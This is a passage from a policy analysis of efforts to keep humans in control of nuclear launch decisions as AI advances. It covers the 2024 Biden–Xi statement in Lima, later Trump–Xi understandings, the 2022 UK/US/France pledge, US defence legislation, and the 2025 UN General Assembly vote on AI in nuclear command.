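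This is the main evidence that China refused, and it is thin. The newspaper quotes Chhabra on American policy but only paraphrases his remarks on China. An opinion article in The Hill repeats the White House's disclosure, so it isn't independent evidence. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, sounded more hopeful at the same conference. He thought China would avoid any discussion that might limit the growth of its arsenal, but might be willing to discuss other nuclear issues, including AI.

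In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on military AI in Seoul. Nearly 100 countries took part, and about 60 of them adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. China did not adopt it. The document called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

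Two months later Xi accepted human control over "the decision". These positions are compatible, because a government that wanted to automate parts of its warning network, or to keep that option open, could reject a text about all actions and accept one about the decision alone. The American aim in Geneva had also been broad. The Washington Times described it as keeping humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control. So the Americans may have moved at least as far towards China's position as China moved towards theirs.

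The timing may have helped as well. Biden had two months left in office, and a modest agreement let Xi leave relations in good order before Trump returned without giving up much. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether China had changed its mind, he told them to ask the Chinese, adding that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside but had it now.

### One sentence in four summaries

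The leaders met for about 90 minutes at Xi's hotel in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Each government wrote its own summary, or readout, and they issued no joint text.

In its readout, the White House gave the nuclear commitment its own sentence, between one about AI safety and one about military AI. Han and Yang, reporting in Chinese for the state news agency Xinhua, put it at the end of a long sentence about AI governance, as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (roughly, "should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons"). Out of context, the Chinese could also mean upholding a decision that humans control nuclear use. The official English translation, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), removes the ambiguity because its key phrase matches the American one word for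 word.

About three and a half hours after that translation, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The text surrounding the nuclear commitment differs across the four versions.

| Point | White House | Han and Yang, in Chinese | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, first summary | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later overview |
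|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation and AI for good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addressing the risks of AI systems and making AI safer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | No | Yes |

China's first summary omitted the point about caution in military AI that appears in the White House's readout, but the later overview lists it among the meeting's "common understandings," which shows that Xi had not refused to endorse it. Chinese readers of the Xinhua report learned about the nuclear commitment but not about the promise of caution. Only the nuclear commitment and the general words about cooperation appear in every version, which is good evidence that both governments regarded the commitment as settled.

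The statement's wording is weaker than the headlines suggested. Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" to maintain human control, or in Chinese held that they "should" maintain it. They did not write that they *will* in either language. "Maintain" also implies that humans are already in control, so the leaders were calling for the present arrangement to continue. The nuclear clause does not mention AI, so a reader has to infer from the surrounding text that the alternative to human control is control by a machine. The link is closer in the Chinese report than in the American one, because the Chinese report covers AI and nuclear weapons in a single sentence.

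### Sullivan's explanation

Reporters asked Sullivan how close the danger was. "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that," he said of handing nuclear weapons over to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He was worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything about either technology. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and a simple principle was a good place to start.

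Sullivan classed the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He defined arms control as concerning how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. China had been unwilling to discuss the size of its arsenal, so the distinction gave the two sides something they could talk about. Sullivan did not predict any further steps. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

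Sullivan's candour about the danger suggests that the leaders gave up something neither of them wanted. That is a reason not to describe Lima as an act of restraint, but it leaves open whether the sentence will be useful later. A preventive rule has to be made before anyone wants the thing it forbids, or at least before anyone has built it. Once a military has an automatic launch system, it also has a budget for it, officers whose careers depend on it and a theory of why the country needs it, so banning the system would be much harder.

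The gaps in the agreement are more serious. Biden and Xi did not define their terms or cover warning and decision-support systems. They also set no date for another meeting on the subject and named no officials to settle disagreements about what the terms mean.

The leaders also left out verification. Lawfare's article had predicted that a shared position might take a while because trust between the two countries was so low and checking compliance so difficult. It took only a year, partly because the leaders did not attempt any checking. An inspector would have to examine the software that connects warning sensors, command posts and missiles. Each government keeps those connections secret because an enemy who understood them could disable them. A government could also change the software after an inspection. Spy satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a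 program gives the launch order.

### Whether Lima mattered

NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. Supporters could fairly call that progress, and Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, described it as "a big victory" for Biden. The American, British and French promise was easy to dismiss as a Western project because it came from three allies. The principle is harder to dismiss that way now that China has endorsed it. Dean had asked China and Russia for a statement in May, and by November China had made one but Russia had not.

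The sentence is also useful to people arguing about later programmes. A foreign diplomat can quote it to either government. Inside China, an officer who proposed an automatic retaliation system would have to explain how the system was consistent with words that Xi had personally endorsed. It is hard to know how much that would matter in a secret meeting, but opponents of the system would have a stronger case than if Xi had said nothing. The statement also put two of the norm's critical states, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, on record together.

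Sceptics can point out that the United States conceded nothing, as it had already promised more in 2022. China may have conceded something, since it had refused a broader text two months earlier, but no one outside its government knows whether the Lima statement changed any Chinese plans. Nobody can verify that either state is keeping the promise, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Whether such a promise can bind a state is a broader question about incentives.

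On balance, the Lima statement mattered as a public record of what two rivals consider proper. Its value depends on whether the next leaders repeat it or ignore it, and repetition adds more when it comes from a US president of the opposing party.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two governments said afterwards that they would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase China had introduced. In a commentary later that month, Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries.

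The summaries of that meeting matched less closely than those from Lima. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

When Xi visited Washington in September, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to create a channel for handling incidents that involve AI and to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The United States also announced a regular dialogue on AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China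 agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Analysts told CBS that the summit brought no breakthrough but that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

A communication channel has a different purpose from a rule about who decides to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose faulty software steered an uncrewed American vessel to follow a Chinese submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Chinese commanders might think the United States was preparing to attack. With a channel in place, an American official could call to explain the fault before anyone acted on that fear. The call would help only if the Americans noticed the fault quickly, admitted it and were believed. The governments listed crisis communications between their militaries as a separate item, so the AI channel may be mostly for civilian accidents. Even so, Biden and Xi's statement in Lima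 had come with no such arrangement.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Their public positions had hardly changed since September. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that competition between the two countries would not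 affect the understanding.

According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026), the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported that Trump himself said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". China's phrase is consistent with what Bessent described, though it is about AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

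The Lima commitment is therefore much better documented than the one from Shenzhen. Both governments published the Lima sentence within a day, in nearly identical words. The only detailed account of the Shenzhen commitment comes from Bessent, an American economic policy official, speaking on television. His account may well be accurate, but after the mismatched summaries in May, outsiders have good reason to wait for China to confirm it.

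### Does wider wording help a nuclear norm?

Launching a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so the Shenzhen understanding should cover it. The understanding could also cover dangers that the Lima commitment missed, such as an AI system ordering a large conventional attack on an enemy's command posts or mobile missile launchers. The enemy could take this as the start of an attempt to disarm it and respond with nuclear weapons while it still could. Humans would have made the nuclear decision, so nobody would have broken the Lima commitment. Bessent's wording, however, would have required human involvement in the conventional attack.

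Unlike the Lima sentence, the phrase "any military decisions" might even cover some of the work that comes before a launch. One could argue that a program makes a military decision when it classifies a radar track as an incoming missile, and that a person therefore has to be involved.

Other parts of the wording are weaker. Being "involved" in a decision is less than controlling it. An officer who loads the target data is involved, and so is one who watches the screen but cannot stop the strike. Bessent's phrase even refers to decisions that the AI *makes*, with a human somewhere in the process, whereas the Lima wording requires human control of the decision. "Major" is also a loose term. Each military would decide for itself which operations are large enough to count, while the Lima sentence applies to any use of a nuclear weapon.

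"Super intelligence" may cause confusion too. In September, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term for AI in general, according to CBS News. Elsewhere it usually means a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. A government that wanted a loophole could say that its warning software is not super intelligence because it does only one narrow task. The Lima sentence avoids this problem because it does not name a technology.

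The larger risk is that the nuclear rule becomes part of a general rule that militaries do not follow. Militaries have strong reasons to let machines act alone in conventional war, for instance when missiles arrive faster than a crew can respond or when jamming cuts a drone off from its operator. They will ask for exceptions, some of them reasonable. If the same wording covers nuclear weapons, each exception will slightly weaken the requirement for "human involvement" there too. A separate nuclear rule can stay strict while governments negotiate rules for drones.

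The wider wording is better than the Lima commitment at preventing a crisis, but worse at defining what must never happen in one. On its own, it blurs the norm against AI launch decisions more than it strengthens it. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks that Reuters reported, but nothing he said withdrew the Lima commitment. The two could work well together if the governments kept them separate.

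Trump and Xi may have another chance to do so within days. Reuters expects them to meet in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Sources quoted in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, said the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it as a backdrop for that meeting. As of 5 December the summit had not taken place, and the unfinished business that Reuters listed for it concerned cuts in import duties and the future of a tariff truce. A written statement from Miami could repeat the Lima sentence unchanged and deal with other military decisions in a separate sentence. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so repeating it would require no new concession from either, and would show that the commitment had survived a change of US president.

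## What the other nuclear powers have promised, and what national law adds

The Lima sentence is the narrower of two US promises about human control. The United States made the broader one in 2022, first with Britain and France and then alone. It covers the work around a launch decision as well as the decision itself, but it is policy, not law. Members of Congress have been trying since 2023 to put a firmer commitment into law, and in June 2026 a Senate committee approved an outright ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

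### The promises of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted their paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference on 29 July 2022. Human control is one of the paper's nine measures for reducing nuclear risk, listed between a promise to keep the weapons secure and an offer to work on better communication links among capitals. The three governments described the commitment to human control as "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were already doing it.

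They also offered the list as a source of measures for the whole conference to endorse. The conference ended that August without an agreed final document because Russia objected to the draft. Russia would have found the list awkward to adopt anyway, since the paper opens by condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine and "reckless nuclear actions".

In October the United States repeated the promise in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. A posture review sets out an administration's nuclear strategy and forces, and this was the first since 2018, according to a Congressional Research Service summary also titled *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" at every step critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

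Neither document mentions AI in its sentence on human control. In the review, that sentence ends a passage on accidental escalation, which argues that the president would have time to think. According to the review, American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and U.S. forces can survive a first strike, so the United States does not depend on firing while an attack is under way. It still keeps the ability to do so. The review promises time for full deliberation only in the "most plausible scenarios", but a human in the loop matters most in the less plausible ones, when a president might have five minutes.

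A new administration can replace a posture review at any time. Officers who have served under Trump still say that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which preserves the narrowest part of the 2022 promise. They have been less definite about the "informing" part, and they want to use more AI there.

Britain has also separately promised, in its defence ministry's June 2022 AI strategy, to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. Unlike the other formulas, the word "political" specifies what kind of human must have control. On a plain reading, an officer acting alone would not satisfy that requirement.

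British practice complicates this reading. Each new prime minister writes a sealed letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, who are to open it if an attack has destroyed the government. A political leader has made the choice, but months or years before the attack and without knowing anything about it. The same difficulty arises when a leader switches on an automatic system in advance, although with the letters a crew must still read the instructions and act on them.

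The French and British policy was still on record in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly took note of it in its resolution on AI and nuclear command. The resolution quotes the 2022 sentence but attributes it only to France and Britain, and cites the narrower Lima wording for the United States. This may only reflect a choice by the drafters, but it means the most widely read UN text on the subject includes only the weaker of the two US promises.

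### The sentence at the military AI summits

In February 2023, the United States first tried to extend the broader promise beyond its two allies. It presented a draft political declaration on military AI in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The draft repeated the sentence from the three-power paper nearly word for word and addressed it to all states. American officials had dropped that sentence by November.

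The sentence appeared again in the second summit's Seoul Blueprint for Action of September 2024, which the United States, Britain and France all endorsed.

The endorsement counts cast some doubt on the American decision to cut the clause. The declaration had 54 endorsements without it by May 2024, and the Blueprint had about 60 with it. The comparison is rough because the texts differ in other ways and the declaration came from Washington. Still, the clause evidently did not deter most of the states willing to sign something about military AI. China endorsed neither text, so removing the clause did not win over the critical state that American officials most wanted.

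At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the closing document. Britain and France endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. The document covered military AI as a whole, so the American decision was not a retreat from human control over nuclear weapons. The lack of support from both countries does suggest that these summits have become a poor place to get Washington and Beijing to repeat that promise together.

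### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

The General Assembly's resolution notes pledges by four of the nine nuclear-armed states and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It mentions none by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though any of them could have made a promise that the preamble leaves out. Four of these five states have public rules about who may order a nuclear strike, and those rules bear indirectly on whether a machine could.

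Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin reissued in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which seems to rule out leaving it to a machine. But if a Russian president can activate Perimeter in a crisis by sending a preliminary command, as Podvig thinks Soviet leaders could, the government might say that the president had already decided.

India's doctrine of January 2003 lets only civilian political leaders authorise nuclear retaliation, through the Nuclear Command Authority. The government announced at the same time that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes, but did not describe them. Pakistan's prime minister chairs its National Command Authority. Both arrangements put people in charge, but they were designed to establish which people had authority, at a time when hardly anyone was asking about AI.

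Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It could not easily make a promise about how it would decide to use them without giving up that policy, though it could endorse a general statement about all countries' nuclear weapons.

North Korea's position is the hardest to reconcile with the norm. A law of September 2022 gives the country's leader all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It also orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. This could mean that officers with standing orders would launch the strike, which all the formulas for human control would permit, or that a machine would. The ambiguity is useful to Kim Jong Un, because an enemy who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing him has to consider both possibilities. A clear promise that a human will always decide would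 weaken the threat a little, which gives North Korea a reason not to make one. The other eight nuclear states mostly do not share that reason.

### A failed bill and a statement of policy

Only the United States has a substantial public record of legislators trying to write the rule into law. On 1 May 2023 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. It would have prohibited using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The ban would also have covered systems that select targets for nuclear weapons, according to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies.

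Congress often legislates this way because it controls spending, and officials who knowingly spend money against its instructions can face penalties. The method suits this subject less well than, say, a ban on buying a certain aircraft, because a launch costs almost nothing once the country has paid for the missile, the crew and the software. The bill targeted operating such a system, and it is less clear that it would have stopped anyone from building one. Its main effect would probably have come earlier, when a Pentagon lawyer or budget officer asked why the department was developing something it could not legally use.

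The bill never left committee, and it lapsed with the end of that Congress on 3 January 2025, as BillTrack50's *S1394* (2023) records.

By then Congress had enacted a milder paragraph on nuclear weapons and AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy and approves spending levels. Biden signed the act for fiscal year 2025 on 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima. The House had passed it by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. These votes were on the entire act, so they show little about support for that paragraph.

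That paragraph is section 1638, and AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces it. The first half gives the "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. Congress is fairly enthusiastic about AI there, saying it could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, provided the military takes particular care not to expose its most critical assets.

The second half declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person has to do before the process can continue. A system that launched missiles unless somebody stopped it would breach the principle, even if an officer were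 monitoring it.

Biden and Xi's Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not how the forces carry it out, while the section covers how the president's decision is carried out and assumes the president will make it. Neither restricts how AI may shape the warning that reaches the president, and Congress encouraged its use there.

Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control. Encode is right about early warning but overstates the guarantee of human control, because that clause uses the word "should" and has no means of enforcement.

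The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, seems to have added little on this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, a team to assess AI models across the department, and a security policy for military AI that must address data poisoning. That policy could matter for missile warning. Neither it nor the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* mentions a rule on AI and nuclear launch, though both documents describe only selected provisions.

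### The ban in the 2027 defence bill

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, proposed a firmer rule. Her office's one-page summary of the bill, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), lists three things the Defense Department could not use AI to do: launch or detonate nuclear weapons, conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and kill with autonomous weapons without human involvement. The secretary of defense could waive the rule on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time in extraordinary circumstances. The waiver would not cover nuclear weapons, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

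Slotkin told reporters in June that she expected her proposal to go into the "base text" of the 2027 defence act, the version that committee leaders agree on before members offer amendments. She saw this as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The text mostly follows a different bill, by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted it. The draft would bar the military from using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Because the ban covers autonomy as well as AI, it should also apply to a rule-based program that fires by itself.

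The committee left out a broader proposal from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. Her bill, introduced on 2 June, would also ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting. The bill's text (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) classes any use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications as a "high-consequence" application. The committee may have left out the targeting ban because it would have restricted work that STRATCOM wants to do, such as using AI to produce new strike options in minutes.

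The rule has become narrower since 2023, when Markey's bill also covered target selection, and it has gained much wider support. Markey's three co-sponsors came from the left of the Senate, whereas the 2026 clause passed a committee with a Republican majority. Biden and Xi similarly accepted a narrower rule to reach agreement, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The draft is clearer than the Shenzhen understanding in that its nuclear ban is categorical and separate from its rules on conventional weapons, so exceptions for drones would not weaken the ban. The conventional weapons rules are much more lenient, requiring only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give later legislators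 some evidence before a disaster.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) traces the Senate proposals to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The senators added nuclear launch to the same package, although the dispute did not concern it and no nuclear accident had prompted them. Advocates of a norm can evidently use a related controversy to build support for it, at least in a committee vote.

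In the autumn, the clause was still far from becoming law. The committee sent its draft to the full Senate on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). By mid-October the House had passed its own version of the defence act, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include AI safeguards in the final act. The two chambers have to agree on a single text, and provisions often disappear at that stage. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the previous year's final version left out a Senate deadline for a new missile.

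### How each commitment could be undone

An executive promise is the easiest to withdraw. A president can order a new posture review, or just stop repeating the promise, without a vote. Classified instructions could change years before public policy does. The joint paper of 2022 is slightly better protected because Britain and France might object if the United States disowned it, but they could not prevent it from doing so.

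Congress would have to pass another law to repeal a statement of policy such as section 1638, but an administration could ignore it much more easily. The section carries no penalty, requires no reports, and lets the administration judge whether a new tool "compromises" a safeguard. It is useful mostly in argument, because an officer or a member of Congress who opposes a programme can cite language that both chambers passed.

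A funding ban is harder to ignore, but it may not last. Congress often attaches such bans to a single year's money, and they lapse unless it renews them. A rule lasts longer if Congress writes it into the United States Code, the permanent collection of federal law. Legislators who wanted to protect land-based missiles from cuts did this in the 2026 act. Every year since fiscal 2017, Congress had told the Air Force to deploy at least 400 of the missiles, and the act moved that requirement into the Code, where it stands until a later Congress changes it.

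The 2027 clause on nuclear launch would be a direct prohibition, not just a limit on spending. It would bind officials more tightly than anything the United States has now, especially if Congress also added it to the U.S. Code. Even then, a president might argue that the Constitution gives the commander in chief the final say over how the forces operate. Because nuclear command systems are secret, only a few members of Congress could discover a breach.

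The table shows the nine governments' positions, excluding the unwritten Shenzhen understanding. For the last five, it lists their rules on who may order a strike, which are not promises about AI.

| Country | Public position | Form | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for all critical actions (2022); human control over the decision (2024); positive human action in carrying it out (2024) | Two executive promises and a statement of policy in law | A new presidential policy for the promises; an act of Congress for the statement |
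| United Kingdom | Human control and involvement in all critical actions (2022); "human political control" (2022) | Executive promises | A new government policy |
| France | Human control and involvement in all critical actions (2022) | Executive promise | A new government policy |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024) | Executive promise | A decision by the leadership |
| Russia | The president decides (doctrine reissued in 2024) | Presidential decree | A new decree |
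| India | Civilian political leaders authorise retaliation (2003) | Government doctrine | A new cabinet decision |
| Pakistan | A National Command Authority under the prime minister controls the weapons | National law | A change in the law |
| Israel | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons | None | Not applicable |
| North Korea | The leader decides, but a strike follows "automatically" if an attack endangers the command system (2022) | National law | A change in the law, which the leader controls |

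## The attempt by non-nuclear states to make the rule universal

The nuclear-armed governments that made these promises chose the wording themselves. In 2025 Mexico tried to make human control a rule for all states by proposing a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, although the text quotes promises that four of them had already made.

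### Mexico's draft

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. UN General Assembly records show that it submitted a draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Mexico and Austria also champion the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty, which outlaws the weapons completely. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The draft went to the First Committee, where all UN members debate and vote on disarmament texts before the Assembly takes them up. Mexico's delegate told the committee on 30 October that the resolution would need no money and create no new body or process (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, transcript, 2025). France, Britain and the United States routinely object to resolutions that mention the ban treaty. The draft left it out, which gave them one fewer reason to vote no.

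Mexico had softened the text during the consultations. Switzerland thanked Mexico for a more focused and balanced version. Egypt voted in favour but regretted how much ambition the text had lost, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The concessions won no votes from nuclear-armed states, but they may have helped with other governments, since Switzerland said the changes had contributed to its vote in favour.

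### What the four paragraphs ask for

A UN resolution gives its reasons in the preamble and lists what the Assembly wants done in numbered operative paragraphs. In the first of these, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems. "Demands" is a strong verb for a body whose resolutions on such matters do not bind its members. The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase repeated in the second and third operative paragraphs. Mexico wanted to avoid any suggestion that nuclear weapons are acceptable so long as a person launches them.

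The second paragraph is the most demanding for the nuclear-weapon states. It urges them to "adopt and publish" policies that affirm human control and put it into operation. To do so, a government would have to turn a principle into procedures, such as a list of the steps that an officer must approve. The Lima statement required neither procedures nor publication. The paragraph also asks governments to tell "relevant forums" how they are carrying out these policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could disclose almost nothing.

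In the third paragraph the Assembly calls for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, that reassure rivals without limiting their weapons. It wants governments to work these out in existing disarmament bodies and at meetings of treaty members. The resolution lacks definitions, and this paragraph comes closest to addressing that. Switzerland thought the text too vague about how the work should proceed, and said it took no account of what is specific to human control in the nuclear field.

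The fourth paragraph put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next annual session, its 81st, in the autumn of 2026.

Mexico supported these requests with the powers' own declarations, which the preamble quotes. Australia said the resolution therefore supported commitments that China, France, Britain and the United States had already made. But none of the four had promised control over entire systems, so a government could stand by its own promise and still object to the Assembly's broader version.

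### The vote

Six of the nine states that voted against the resolution have nuclear weapons. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Twenty-two member states did not vote.

For context, the Assembly voted the same day on two other texts, one urging states to join the ban treaty and the other dealing with military AI in general.

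| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| The ban treaty | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |

Mexico's resolution on AI and the ban treaty's resolution had almost the same number of supporters, but the ban treaty's had five times as many opponents. At least 36 states that opposed the ban treaty's resolution therefore did not oppose Mexico's. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, voted against the ban treaty text in committee but only abstained on Mexico's. Australia, another American ally, and Iran agree on few nuclear subjects, but both voted for Mexico's resolution. Iran's delegate said that nuclear decisions must never be delegated to autonomous systems.

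Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States opposed the general resolution on military AI, but France and Britain did not. Both governments were evidently willing to let the Assembly discuss military AI, and objected only when the subject was nuclear command.

### The reasons they gave

In a short speech explaining its vote, Russia gave the most complete case against the resolution. Its delegate called the text premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, which would make any commitment speculative and open to varied interpretations. He also said that separating nuclear AI from the wider military balance would be counterproductive, and wanted such talks to take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential".

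Russia's point about definitions is fair, since the existing formulas for human control lead to different conclusions in important cases. It is less persuasive as a reason to do nothing, because Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence without defining its terms, and the resolution's third paragraph proposes talks to reach the common understanding that Russia found lacking. Russia's real objection may be to who would take part in those talks.

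France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of Britain and the United States as well, objects in one short paragraph that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as helping inspectors verify that a country has given up its weapons. It does not discuss whether AI could make missile warnings more accurate, while two paragraphs of its preamble describe what could go wrong.

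Other governments shared the complaint but did not vote no. Australia wanted more balance and voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, though it wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on a paragraph about technical failures because it thought the paragraph confused ordinary computer faults with dangers specific to AI. Japan abstained because it also wanted more balance, and offered to keep talking to Mexico. The lack of praise for AI is therefore unlikely to fully explain three votes against.

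Mexico could not easily have offered that praise. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* reports that Mexico told the same committee the world must "avoid a narrative of the benefits of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Mexico thought that talk of efficiency encouraged more efficient militarisation when governments should be trying to prevent conflict. American commanders value AI in this field because it is more efficient, so the disagreement is about more than the wording of the text.

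Pakistan abstained because it found the resolution too narrow. According to United Nations transcripts, its delegate warned that decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems outside NC3 could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. This is a serious gap, because a conventional strike recommended by an AI system could provoke a nuclear response from a country whose NC3 contained no AI. But Pakistan also objected to being asked for more disclosure, saying the text overlooked how differently nuclear-armed states handle sensitive information about their command systems.

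India also abstained, saying that AI might improve NC3 and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders closely control the weapons and the country's military AI is at an early stage. But it also argues that a rigid doctrine would be too risky for India while China and Pakistan are developing their forces. Abstaining leaves India free to decide later whether to automate.

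China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS. China's speech on a different resolution that week suggests that it may have disliked the request in Mexico's text to publish national policies, even though it had accepted human control in Lima. In the speech, China opposed turning nuclear transparency into a uniform standard and said that countries should decide for themselves what to reveal.

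Israel and North Korea did not explain their votes on this resolution. Neither appears among the speakers listed in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will.

### Did they reject the rule or its authors?

Most of the nuclear-armed states endorsed the principle in their speeches while refusing to support the resolution. The simplest reading of the vote is that they do not accept the norm, but in that case their speeches should have avoided the principle or argued against it.

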